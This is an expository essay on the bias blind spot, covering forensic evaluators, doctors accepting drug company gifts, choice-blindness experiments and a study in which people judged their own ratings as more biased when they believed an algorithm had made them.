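A much larger survey found evaluators more candid than this might suggest. Patricia Zapf and colleagues asked 1,099 mental health professionals who carry out evaluations for courts about cognitive bias. This is a broader category that includes the influence of expectations as well as loyalties. Palo Alto University's *Cognitive bias* summarises the results, published in 2018. Eighty-six per cent considered bias a cause for concern in the forensic sciences generally and 79 per cent in forensic evaluation, but only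 52 per cent in their own evaluations. More of them also saw bias in their peers' judgements than in their own.

These percentages could all be accurate, and they show how evaluators see themselves rather than how many are mistaken. Their ideas about how to deal with bias are more worrying. Eighty-seven per cent agreed that evaluators who consciously try to set aside their prior beliefs and expectations are less influenced by them. Zapf and colleagues interpreted this as faith in willpower, although one reviewer pointed out that people could agree and still think the effort helps only a little. Even that is doubtful, because asking people to be objective made no difference in the death-penalty experiment.

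Only 41 per cent of the evaluators had received training about bias. Those who had were more likely to consider bias a cause for concern, while more experienced evaluators were less likely to see it as a concern in the field or in their own work. The survey can't show what caused either difference. Experienced evaluators might have been less biased, or they might have trained when hardly anybody discussed bias. Murrie's experiment gives little support to the first explanation, because more experienced evaluators did not show smaller effects.

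In a companion survey published in 2017, Jeff Kukucka and colleagues questioned 403 forensic science examiners, who analyse physical evidence such as fingerprints, in 21 countries. Many of these examiners, too, acknowledged bias in others but not in themselves, and most thought they were immune to it or could reduce it by willpower. Fewer than half supported blind testing, in which examiners work without information that might sway them.

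Zappala, Reed and colleagues (2018), in *Anything You Can Do, I Can Do Better*, tried to reduce reliance on introspection among 80 forensic mental health professionals, many of whom endorsed it as a way of reducing bias. The intervention had no effect, whereas reading about unconscious influences removed the blind spot among Pronin and Kugler's students. Professionals may be harder to persuade, perhaps because they have spent years believing that they can set their preferences aside.

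### A more structured way to reason

Experts could instead follow a procedure that makes them consider the other side's case. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) tested a method that Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. The analyst lists the evidence, marks whether each item fits each possible explanation, and discards items that fit them all equally well. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.

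Otzipka and Volbert gave an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse to 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess the credibility of witness statements. They randomly assigned each participant the role of an expert working for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyer, or for the court. About half the participants then used Heuer's method to compare three possibilities: that the abuse had happened, that the accusation was a deliberate lie, and that other people's suggestions had shaped the child's account. The others followed the usual German practice, which also requires experts to consider alternative explanations, but with less structure.

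Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the allegations were to be credible, and picked the evidence they found most compelling. The evidence score in the table would be 1 if all the evidence they picked supported the allegations and −1 if all of it supported the defence.

| Hired by | Credibility, usual practice | Credibility, Heuer's method | Evidence score, usual practice | Evidence score, Heuer's method |
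|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged victim's lawyer | 27.6 | 26.8 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| Court | 24.2 | 31.6 | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Defence | 21.5 | 19.0 | −0.80 | −0.94 |

Everyone leaned towards the defence, which is understandable because German experts must rule out other explanations before they call a statement credible. Those hired by the defence chose evidence that favoured it more strongly. Heuer's method did not detectably reduce the difference between the sides, and in this sample the difference was slightly larger among those who used it.

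The differences between the sides were small. The difference in evidence scores was barely significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.047), and the difference in credibility ratings fell just short (p = 0.060). The results therefore give little reason to think that being hired affects which evidence experts stress but not what they conclude. The participants had also read a letter and a summary of a phone call presenting the views of whoever had hired them, so they may have been responding to one-sided arguments rather than to being hired.

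Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier projects with similar remedies. Melanie Sauerland and colleagues shifted people's assessments by giving them letters from the defence or the prosecution. Neither telling people to consider information on both sides nor giving them three alternative scenarios reduced the bias. A second team used the same letters but could not produce the bias. When that team combined its two experiments, considering other scenarios had a very small effect on judgements of guilt. The remedies may be weak, but they are also hard to test when the bias does not appear reliably.

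### Hiding the side from the expert

Blinding withholds information that could influence experts, rather than asking them to correct for its influence. Orchestras do this by holding auditions behind a screen. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, credit the screens with increasing the proportion of women in orchestras, although the economists who studied the auditions cautioned that some of their estimates were imprecise. Similarly, American courts generally withhold a defendant's criminal record from the jury until it has decided on guilt.

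An intermediary could blind a forensic psychologist to which side is the client by removing the lawyer's letter and anything else that identified the client before passing on the file. The psychologist would score the offender and return the result before learning who had asked for it. An expert who doesn't know which side is the client can't favour it, whether because of money, loyalty or something the lawyer said. Blinding works even if the expert doesn't notice a bias or believe there is one.

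Murrie's experiment indirectly supports this. The two groups differed only in which side they thought they were working for and what the lawyer told them, so without that information their scores should have differed only by chance. But the experiment had no blind group, and a real file may reveal which side hired the expert. An expert who interviews the offender in person will often find out who arranged the meeting.

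Experts can't always do without context. A fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know that a suspect has confessed, but a psychologist may need to know a lot about the life of the person being evaluated. Zapf and colleagues suggest that limiting the information experts receive may be feasible for some parts of a forensic evaluation but not others, and that researchers still need to find out which.

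Controlling the order in which experts see information is a compromise. Forensic scientists call one version linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner gets other information about the case later, and only if needed. Examiners may revise their earlier judgement but have to record the change, so a court can see what they thought before and after the new information. A psychologist could similarly write down scores for the traits in the file before reading the lawyer's account of the case.

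*Cognitive Bias in Forensic Science* (2021) argues that contextual information can bias examiners and weaken the value of their evidence. In a 2006 study, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years before, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called it a match. The sample was tiny, experts sometimes change their minds without any prompting, and the study tested the effect of expectations rather than loyalty to a client.

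The best evidence that order matters when people have a side comes from outside forensic work. In both the mock lawsuit and Little and Nunnari's second experiment, people disagreed less if they learned their side after reading the material, although Little and Nunnari still found a gap between the sides. An expert who scores a file before meeting the lawyer could still move toward the lawyer's side when interpreting the score or preparing to testify, so the written record of the first judgement is important.

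These procedures take time and money. Somebody has to decide what is relevant, edit the file and keep track of who has seen what, and a small practice may have nobody to do this. This intermediary could also make mistakes or be biased. Hertwig and colleagues point out that ignoring information can perpetuate injustice, so an intermediary who removes too much could do harm, for example by leaving out an illness that explains an offender's behaviour.

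An easier option, which Palo Alto University recommends along with blinding, is for experts to keep a record of their scores and compare the averages for prosecution and defence cases. They then examine their behaviour instead of their thoughts. But lawyers on the two sides may send them different kinds of offenders, so the averages could differ without any bias, and an expert who would rather not find a bias can use this explanation to dismiss the difference.

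Blinding also doesn't stop lawyers from shopping for opinions. Suppose a prosecutor sends a file to three experts who don't know who is asking, and calls only the one who gives the highest score. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the highest of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This equals the largest effect in Murrie's experiment, even though all three experts are impartial. To prevent this, courts would have to require lawyers to disclose every opinion they sought, or appoint the experts themselves.

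## Doctors and gifts from drug companies

Drug companies work hard to win doctors over, though they don't hire them to take their side as lawyers hire experts. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, report that the companies spent more than $27 billion on marketing in the United States in 2012, about 85 per cent of it on doctors. Much of this paid for visits by sales representatives, who often bring lunch. Since 2013, US law has required companies to report such gifts, so researchers can study the effects of gifts without relying on doctors' own accounts.

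### Lunches and pens

Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed first- and second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) on one university's internal medicine programme. Of the 117 residents, 105 replied. Sixty-one per cent said that contact with the drug industry and its promotions did not influence their prescribing, but only 16 per cent believed the same of other doctors.

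Most residents approved of seven of the nine kinds of promotion they were asked about, and they judged a gift more by its cost than by whether it was educational. Thirteen considered conference lunches inappropriate and 18 considered pens inappropriate, but all of them had accepted the gift they objected to. Pens are easy to refuse, though lunch at a teaching conference may be hard to avoid.

Later surveys found a similar gap between doctors' views of themselves and of others. I.M. Matters' *Most physicians think free lunches, small gifts OK* (2010) describes a survey of almost 600 doctors and medical students in New York. About 35 per cent said free food or gifts would affect their own prescribing, and 52 per cent said such gifts would influence their colleagues.

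The residents' answers do not strictly contradict each other. If two doctors in five are influenced, 61 per cent can truthfully say that they are not, and everybody can truthfully say that some other doctors are. But at least 45 per cent of the residents (61 minus 16) must have said that they were not influenced without saying the same of other doctors. If they meant that most doctors are influenced, and if residents are much like other doctors, then some of them were wrong, since the members of a group can't on average be less biased than the group. The figures do not show which residents were wrong, because one who ignored every sales pitch would have given the same answer as one who was mistaken.

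The residents might also have been right about themselves and too cynical about everyone else. In an interview about the New York survey, I.M. Matters (2010) quotes the view that people probably underestimate the influence on themselves rather than overestimate it in others. Surveys alone can't settle this. *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians* reports that in Japan 56 per cent of the public but only 10 per cent of doctors thought that restaurant meals influence prescribing, and either group could be mistaken.

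Larkin, Pericin and colleagues (2021), in *GPs' perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry*, interviewed 21 GPs and one trainee in Ireland, most of whom felt that the industry unconsciously influenced their prescribing. They had presumably inferred this from what they knew about marketing, as an outsider would. They may have been warier than most GPs, since the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and seven participants refused to meet sales representatives in their surgeries.

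### Companies choose whom to feed

Comparing the prescriptions of doctors who do and don't accept meals is not enough to test these beliefs, because companies choose which doctors to visit, just as lawyers choose their experts. If sales representatives visit doctors who have many suitable patients, those doctors will prescribe more of the company's drug even if the meals have no effect.

The comparison can also hide a real effect, if representatives visit doctors who seldom prescribe the drug but might be persuaded to prescribe it more. Suppose a doctor who gets meals writes 134 prescriptions a year for a drug, but would write 100 without the meals. A colleague who gets no meals writes 135. Anyone comparing the two would conclude that the meals made no difference.

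Something like this seems to have happened with statins, which lower cholesterol. In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) studied about 12,000 American cardiologists in 2011 and 2012, when Pfizer was promoting Lipitor and AstraZeneca was promoting Crestor. About two thirds of the cardiologists had accepted a meal from at least one of the companies, though few got more than $160 worth from either company in a year. In the raw figures, each brand's market share was slightly smaller among doctors its maker had fed (3.3 per cent) than among the others (3.6 per cent).

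To isolate the effect of the meals, the researchers needed something that made some doctors less likely to get them but was unrelated to the doctors themselves. They used the strictness of conflict-of-interest rules at teaching hospitals, as scored by the American Medical Student Association. If a large hospital restricts sales visits, a company has less reason to send representatives to the area, so doctors who practise nearby also get fewer meals, even though the hospital's rules don't apply to them.

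Suppose that 60 out of 100 doctors get meals in a region where hospitals have lax rules, and 50 out of 100 do in a similar region with strict rules. If the doctors in the first region write 300 more prescriptions in total for the promoted drug, and meals are the only relevant difference, then the ten extra doctors who got meals account for all 300, an average of 30 each. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this calculation, which also let them estimate how the effect varied between doctors.

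The method fails if strict rules coincide with something else that affects prescribing, such as a local distrust of expensive brands. Grennan and colleagues adjusted for many characteristics of the doctors, their patients, their hospitals and their regions. The results were similar whichever of these they included, as long as they kept the regional ones. This makes the problem less likely, but an unmeasured difference between regions could still have affected the estimates.

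### How much the meals changed

For the average cardiologist, a relationship with a company that included meals raised prescribing of the company's statin by 34 per cent. But the effect varied widely among doctors, and at the 10th percentile the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

Some doctors who say that lunches don't influence them are therefore probably right. But most of the doctors whom lunches would not have influenced weren't getting them. Grennan and colleagues estimate that meals raised prescribing by about 54 per cent among the doctors whom companies targeted, and would have raised it by only 8 per cent among those they avoided. For about 95 per cent of the doctors who got no meals, the predicted effect was indistinguishable from zero.

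Drug companies seem to have chosen well which doctors to buy meals for. They keep detailed records of what doctors prescribe and how those doctors responded to earlier visits. The typical relationship earned a company about $2,400 after costs, while buying meals for the typical doctor it had passed over would have lost it about $1,200. The companies sometimes chose badly, since more than a tenth of the actual relationships lost money. Still, even when a doctor feels unmoved by regular lunches, the company has probably looked at the doctor's prescriptions and decided that the lunches are worth paying for.

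The study cannot show how often doctors who deny being influenced are right, because it did not include the cardiologists' opinions of themselves. Its estimates for individual doctors are also predictions based on each doctor's characteristics and whether they got meals.

The size of the average effect is uncertain too. According to Carey and colleagues, Grennan and colleagues estimated it at roughly 70 per cent in a 2018 version of their statin study. Carey's team studied all the promoted drugs in Medicare Part D, the government's drug insurance for elderly and disabled people, and compared each doctor's prescribing of a drug before and after a payment. The number of patients taking the drug rose by only about 2 per cent in the six months after a payment. The estimates may differ partly because Carey's team measured what a single payment adds, whereas Grennan's measured the effect of a whole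 relationship. Statins may also be unusual among promoted drugs.

Besides providing food, representatives describe the drug's benefits and remind doctors that it exists. Gifts can also create a sense of obligation, which *Pharmaceutical marketing and patient trust* (Makowska, Ozaki and Ozieranski, 2026) describes as one of the main ways they work. One of the Irish GPs had let a company pay for a conference, including meals and a hotel, and then felt that its representative expected the GP to move patients to the company's drug.

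### Influence without harm

A lunch that influences what doctors prescribe may leave their patients better or worse off. In the statin study, some patients who would otherwise have gone without a statin got one because of the meals. This was probably good for them, since guidelines from the American College of Cardiology implied that statin use should rise by 24 per cent. Others got an expensive brand instead of a cheap generic. Patients paid about seven times as much for the brands, and insurers also paid far more.

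Grennan and colleagues estimate that banning meals would have reduced use of the two brands by 19 per cent on average, and use of all statins by 5 per cent. About 42 per cent of the extra brand prescriptions went to patients who would otherwise have taken a generic.

Whether patients gained overall depends on how much doctors and patients undervalued statins before the meals. If they had valued statins correctly, the meals would have left patients worse off. When insurers' costs are included, assuming patients eventually pay them through premiums or taxes, the meals helped patients only if people undervalued a month's supply by more than $225.

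To estimate the actual figure, the researchers used a clinical trial in which five years of statins added about 0.69 years of life for patients of Medicare age who took them consistently. After adjusting for patients who don't take them consistently, they valued a month's supply at $516. Doctors and patients had been prescribing and buying statins as if they were worth $368 less. The $368 gap is well above $225, so the researchers concluded that the payments had benefited patients.

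The conclusion depends on the cardiologists' patients being similar to those in the trial, who were British and had heart disease, other blocked arteries or diabetes. Patients would still have gained overall even if only 62 per cent of them had benefited as much as the trial patients and the rest had not benefited at all. But the result applies to a drug that doctors were prescribing too little, and Grennan and colleagues warn against applying it to every drug. They point to evidence that marketing the opioid OxyContin to doctors had devastating effects.

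Carey and colleagues found that when five major drugs lost their patents, doctors who had taken payments from the manufacturers moved patients to generics as quickly as other doctors did. They also found that payments did not lead doctors to prescribe less effective drugs in the three classes they examined. But they could not tell whether each drug suited the patient who got it, and spending on the promoted drugs rose.

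So a doctor who wrongly denies being influenced may still be right that no patient suffered. A minority of the Irish GPs made the more modest claim that the industry influenced them only in ways that improved their prescribing. This could be true of some doctors, but a doctor who enjoyed the lunches would also want to believe it.

### Doctors who put others first

Doctors may respond differently to gifts partly because some care more than others about their own gain. Huang, Li and Basu measured this difference with a version of the dictator game in *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*. American cardiologists and primary care doctors divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger 25 times, while the cost of giving varied. One of the 25 decisions, picked at random, was for real money.

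The researchers classed doctors as altruistic if their choices clearly gave more weight to the stranger's money than to their own. Only 48 of the 267 doctors met this standard. The other 219 included doctors who gave equal weight to both, so not all of them were selfish. The researchers then looked up the doctors' payments from drug companies and their Medicare prescriptions between 2014 and 2019.

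| | Altruistic doctors | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Received at least one payment | 69% | 82% |
| Average number of payments a year | 8.4 | 18.3 |
| Average value of payments a year | $1,600 | $2,832 |
| Change in yearly spending on a drug, one year after first payment for it | −$3,426 | +$1,651 |

The difference in average value in these raw figures could be due to chance. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, specialty and type of practice, Huang and colleagues estimate that the other doctors received $1,775 (111 per cent) more a year than the altruistic ones. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, put the gap at 254 per cent, so its exact size is not very reliable. The link may exist because altruistic doctors turn down more offers, because companies make them fewer offers, or both.

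The last row of the table compares doctors who had received their first payment for a drug with doctors who would receive one later. When the researchers also included doctors who never received one, altruistic doctors' prescribing of a drug turned out to have been rising already before their first payment. After adjusting for such trends, the researchers could no longer detect any change among altruistic doctors, but the increase among other doctors remained. So the evidence that payments raise prescribing among most doctors is stronger than the evidence that they lower it among altruistic ones.

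The two groups differed most on diabetes drugs and blood thinners, many of which are close substitutes. They differed little on heart drugs, some of which have few alternatives, and cardiologists prescribed more of these after a payment whether or not they were altruistic. Huang and colleagues suggest that sales visits can provide useful information about such drugs. If so, an altruistic doctor might prescribe more of them after a visit in order to help patients.

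Doctors can't safely assume that they belong to the altruistic group, even though these results give some of them another reason to think that payments don't sway them. The students who predicted that they would buy a daffodil for charity greatly overestimated their own generosity, and a doctor could make the same mistake.

### Trusting one's own professionalism

Doctors often say that their professionalism protects them from undue influence. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest at Cornell University, argues that this confidence can make them more vulnerable to it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The dark side to professionalism* (2022) explains her reasoning. People can protect themselves by refusing a gift, or by accepting it and trying to correct for its influence. Those who trust their own objectivity see less need to refuse, and they watch themselves less closely after accepting.

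In *The Professionalism Paradox* (2022), Sah tested part of this argument on 400 managers. They rated how well they could stay objective and resist unwanted influence, then said whether they would accept gifts in several imaginary situations. According to Lab Manager's *Sense of ‘Professionalism’ Linked to Unethical Behavior*, managers with a greater sense of professionalism were more likely to say they would accept gifts from people with questionable or unclear agendas. They also expected the gifts to influence them less.

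The second finding adds little, because people who have just said they can resist influence will naturally predict that they would resist a particular gift. The first is more informative, but it comes from managers imagining gifts, not from doctors receiving them. It also doesn't show that the confident managers were wrong about themselves, or that confidence made them accept, since people who like accepting gifts may persuade themselves that gifts do no harm.

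*Deep Professionalism* (Sah, 2024) argues that confidence leads to more biased decisions, based partly on hiring research in which people who strongly believed in their own objectivity showed more bias. Sah also points out that doctors get no feedback about influence. A doctor learning a procedure usually finds out quickly if it goes wrong, but never finds out that a lunch from a drug company influenced a prescription. Patients vary so much that even an outsider can't identify bias in one doctor's decisions.

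Sah recommends that doctors say "It is unknown how much I've been influenced" instead of saying that financial ties don't affect them. She also thinks they should refuse all gifts, even small ones that their hospital allows. The statin study suggests that doctors can sometimes say a little more than that, since regular meals from a company are a sign that it expects them to respond. But doubt may not be enough to make people refuse gifts, since the residents who disapproved of free pens had taken them anyway.

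### Disclosure and gift bans

The American reporting law lets doctors accept gifts but makes the records public. This seems to have made patients more suspicious of doctors in general, though it could also help them judge their own doctors' advice. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* surveyed 1,388 adults repeatedly and found that disclosure was linked to lower trust in their own doctors, whether or not they knew their doctors had received payments, so even doctors who accepted nothing may have lost some of their patients' trust. Patients may react better when doctors tell them about payments directly. *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy* cites studies in which patients trusted doctors who did this more, or about as much as before.

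Disclosure may also change what companies give. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* links the law to more frequent payments to orthopaedic surgeons, mostly food and drink, but with a lower median value. The paper suggests that disclosure may be reducing undue influence. Carey and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because they found a similar rise in prescribing when they looked only at small payments. They therefore expect limits on the value of gifts to make little difference.

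The evidence for bans is stronger. A 2017 study led by Ian Larkin examined restrictions on sales visits or gifts at 19 teaching hospitals in five states. It compared 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, using more than 16 million prescriptions, according to I.M. Matters (2017). Carnegie Mellon University reports that the average promoted drug had 19.3 per cent of its market before the restrictions and that its share then fell by 8.7 per cent, which would take it to about 17.6 per cent. The decrease was clear at some hospitals but not at others.

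None of the hospitals had banned sales representatives completely. The most common rule banned meals and other small gifts but still allowed visits, which suggests that the gifts mattered as well as the sales talk. However, representatives who can't bring lunch may get less of a doctor's time.

Like blinding, a ban works even on doctors who don't believe they are biased. But it also removes any benefit the visits might have had. Larkin's study measured the drugs' market share, not patients' health. Grennan and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow meals promoting drugs that have good evidence behind them but are prescribed too little, though they admit this would be much harder to run than a ban.

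Doctors can support restrictions without admitting that they are influenced. More than two thirds of the residents in the 2001 survey thought it appropriate for a hospital or medical school to have rules about contact with the industry. Since 61 per cent said the industry did not influence them, at least a quarter must have held both opinions. They may have wanted the rules for their colleagues' sake, but the rules would apply to them as well.

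## One's own reasoning shown as someone else's

Some doctors who think gifts influence their colleagues more than themselves may be right, since they are comparing different people. Similarly, people may find more faults in a stranger's argument than in their own because they are harder on strangers, or because the stranger's argument is worse. To separate these explanations, researchers can show people their own work and tell them someone else produced it. If people then judge it more harshly, the quality of the work can't be the reason.

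### Rejecting an argument one has just written

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, cognitive scientists at Lund University in Sweden, have often misled people about their own choices. In a 2012 study, they and a colleague gave people a survey on moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to do something that might harm the innocent. They used sleight of hand to reverse some of the answers, then asked people to defend them. Participants often missed the switch and gave detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had said. The researchers call this choice blindness.

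Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, used the same trick with logic problems. In a problem of the kind they used, a shop sells apples among other things, none of the apples are organic, and readers must say what follows about the fruit in the shop. The right answer is that some of the fruit is not organic, which relies on the unstated premise that apples are fruit. The tempting answer that none of the fruit is organic is wrong because the shop may sell organic pears.

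In the first experiment, 237 Americans worked through five problems online. For each, they chose one of five answers and wrote a short argument for it. They then saw each problem again with a reminder of their answer, alongside a different answer and argument supposedly from another participant. They could keep or change their answer.

On one of the five problems, the researchers swapped the answers. Suppose a participant had written that none of the fruit was organic because none of the apples were. The screen showed the correct answer, "some of the fruit is not organic", as the participant's own, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's. Participants who had been right saw the most common wrong answer presented as their own. In both cases, anyone who kept the answer attributed to them was rejecting their own argument.

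Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked who had noticed it. The last three rows of the table cover only people who had not noticed, excluding a few who switched to a third answer.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument | 60 of 108 (56%) | 50 of 86 (58%) |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
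| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |

More than half of these people rejected an argument they had thought good enough to write a few minutes earlier. Some may only have been sticking with the answer they believed they had given, but that doesn't explain why they were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones. They may have seen the flaw in the argument, or recognised the right answer once they thought it was theirs.

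Being stricter also led them to make mistakes. In the first experiment, 42 people who had been wrong ended up with the right answer, but 18 who had been right ended up with a wrong one. Overall, the share of right answers rose from 41 to 62 per cent.

People might have improved simply because they saw the problems twice. To test this, the second experiment had participants give a quick answer, then return to the problem, write an argument for their answer and change it if they wished. This second look did not help. Most participants kept their first answer, and they were about as likely to drop a right one (13 per cent) as a wrong one (17 per cent). Among those who later missed the swap, the share of right answers fell from 53 to 43 per cent when they wrote their own arguments, then rose to 64 per cent when they saw those arguments presented as someone else's.

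### Who noticed, and what else changed

Trouche and colleagues excluded about half the participants from the main analysis because they said they had noticed the swap. These participants had also done better on the problem. In the first experiment, 64 per cent of those who had answered correctly said they had noticed, compared with 41 per cent of those who had answered incorrectly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

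Inattention could explain why people missed the swap, but not why they rejected more bad arguments than good ones. Leaving out so many good reasoners does affect the headline figure, because people who had been wrong were the most likely to reject their own argument. About 53 per cent of all participants in the first experiment had answered the altered problem correctly. If everyone had behaved like those who missed the swap, the share who rejected their own argument would have been

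0.53 × 41% + 0.47 × 66% = 53%

This is only slightly below the reported 56 per cent. The true figure could be lower, since people who remember an argument may have thought harder about it and written a better one.

Some of those who said they had noticed may also have been mistaken, since people can easily think they saw through a trick once it has been explained to them. Only about a third of them could identify the altered problem, and someone guessing among the five problems would be right a fifth of the time.

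The swap made the argument appear to be somebody else's and also made it support an answer the participant no longer seemed to hold. Trouche and colleagues made both changes deliberately, because the two usually go together when people argue. They also cite research showing that people examine an argument less carefully if they agree with its conclusion, even when somebody else wrote it. So attributing an argument to someone else might make little difference by itself.

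Nobody has much at stake in whether a shop's fruit is organic, so these experiments show carelessness rather than motivated reasoning. Showing people their own argument as someone else's might also leave their motive in place, since somebody who wants the death penalty to deter murder will still want that when the argument is attributed to another person. The survey on moral questions suggests that people can adopt a position falsely attributed to them even on serious subjects, but the researchers asked them to defend that position, not to assess their own earlier arguments against it.

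The second experiment closely reproduced the main result of the first, but the same team ran both with the same set of problems. An independent study on a subject that people care about would reveal more about motivated reasoning.

### Reasoning as a tool for persuading people

The argumentative theory of reasoning would explain the results. Hugo Mercier had helped to propose the theory before he took part in this research. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) presented it as an alternative to the more usual view that people reason to improve their own beliefs and decisions.

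In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier explains the idea with the example of a couple, Sarah and Martin, who are choosing between a flat in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Sarah prefers Soho and won't change her mind just because Martin wants Brooklyn, so he has to give her a reason. He says his commute would be shorter. She objects that hers would be longer, and he replies that she goes to work only twice a week.

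Martin could have thought of Sarah's objection in advance, but he would also have had to prepare for many others that she never raised. Starting with a weak argument and improving it if she objects takes less work. He also has no reason to look for arguments in favour of Soho, since Sarah can do that herself. As a listener, Sarah needs to be more careful, because she loses out if she accepts a bad argument or rejects a good one. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but demanding and fair when they evaluate other people's.

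When people reason alone, nobody objects to their arguments. Someone who thinks the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs ten cents will find a reason to think so and stop there. Mercier thinks the same can happen in a group that already agrees, because its members add arguments for their shared opinion without examining them, and may become more extreme. Reasoning should work best when people disagree and exchange arguments. Most people fail to solve problems like the bat-and-ball one alone, but Trouche and colleagues cite studies in which people who were given an argument for the right answer found it convincing.

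One objection is that the way people reason now does not show what reasoning evolved for. The philosophers Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, accept that reasoning resembles a conversation and may have begun as one, but they think its function is to help people deliberate. On their account, someone privately weighing two job offers is using reasoning for its proper purpose, even if they do it badly. Either account could explain why people wrote lazy arguments about fruit.

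Mascarenhas (2019) finds Mercier and Sperber convincing about deliberate reasoning but thinks they condemn a whole field of research too broadly. In Mascarenhas's view, other theories of reasoning could stop trying to explain the findings that involve weighing reasons, and would probably explain the rest better.

It is also doubtful that listeners are as fair as the theory predicts. Edwards and Smith's participants put extra effort into refuting unwelcome arguments, which looks demanding but not especially fair. Mercier replies that people can recognise a good argument and still reject its conclusion because they have stronger reasons on the other side. For example, Sarah can admit that Martin's commute counts in favour of Brooklyn and still prefer Soho.

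Mercier and Sperber (2019) offer some evidence that listeners can be fair to people they distrust. They describe an experiment in which participants read equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations. They also point out that a competent audience will find a mathematical proof just as convincing when it comes from a scoundrel. This answers only part of the objection, because people who treat a distrusted speaker fairly can still be biased against a conclusion they dislike.

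The debating tournaments also fit the theory poorly. After debaters had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, the two sides disagreed nearly as much as before. A defender of the theory could reply that debaters have to keep defending their side whatever they hear, so they listen for points to answer rather than for reasons to change their minds. That is plausible, but it means that exchanging arguments is less likely to help when people are not free to concede.

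### Ratings attributed to an algorithm

People have more reason to be defensive about racial bias than about a logic problem. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) tested whether people would recognise biases in their own decisions more easily if they thought an algorithm had made the decisions.

The researchers ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants in total. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first. Participants saw fictional listings from the rental site Airbnb, each with a star rating and a host's name that was distinctively African American or distinctively white, and said how likely they were to rent each one. They then read about research on how a host's race can bias such ratings. Finally, they looked at a set of ratings and judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely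 it was that this bias had influenced those ratings.

Some participants saw their own ratings, labelled as their own. Others saw their own ratings but believed they came from an algorithm or another person. A fourth group saw the ratings of a real algorithm that had learned from their choices.

People saw more bias in ratings they thought came from an algorithm than in ratings they knew were their own, even when the ratings were identical. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in other people's. The same pattern appeared when participants rated ride-hailing drivers whose photographs revealed their age, gender and attractiveness. It also appeared among people in the group that the bias would harm, such as women and Black participants.

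The disguised ratings are the best evidence because people judged identical ratings differently. A real algorithm might exaggerate a person's bias, so people who saw more bias in its ratings could have been right.

People suspected the algorithm of bias no more than they suspected other people. If they had expected bias because they had heard that algorithms are often biased, they should have suspected it more. The gap between the algorithm and themselves appeared for race, which should not have mattered, but not for star ratings, a reasonable consideration that they thought had influenced both about equally.

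Another possibility is that people recognised the bias in their own ratings but did not want to admit it. To test this, the researchers offered a cash bonus to participants whose judgement matched that of another participant who had seen the same ratings. The bonus rewarded agreement rather than accuracy, but it should still have given anyone who privately suspected their own ratings a reason to say so, because a stranger would probably suspect them too. The gap remained despite the bonus.

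Morewedge explains the gap partly by the introspection illusion. An organiser who has invited only men to speak on a panel may remember not thinking about gender, while the audience sees only that every speaker is a man. When people believe an algorithm made their decisions, they judge it as the audience would. Participants with a larger bias blind spot also showed a larger gap between how they judged the algorithm and how they judged themselves, which fits this explanation.

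Self-protection may also matter. In Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), Morewedge says that people find it threatening to think that race influenced their ratings. This would explain why people admit that stars influenced them but not that race did. But introspection would also explain this, because people can remember thinking about the stars.

The gap alone does not show which judgement was more accurate. In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings they had seen, and they were more likely to do so when they thought the ratings were an algorithm's. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, this greater willingness to make corrections left the final ratings less biased on average.

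However, the researchers had just told participants which bias to look for. An employer reviewing old hiring decisions would first have to think of the right one. The participants also corrected past ratings, and might not have rated new listings any more fairly. Someone who blames an algorithm for bias may still not accept that they are biased themselves.

### Getting the same effect without deception

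In both studies, people who thought their own work was someone else's found faults that they had missed or excused when they knew it was theirs. They were therefore already able to find such faults, at least when the problem had a right answer or somebody had named the bias. A useful correction might only have to get people to use this ability, but they can't present their own work to themselves as someone else's.

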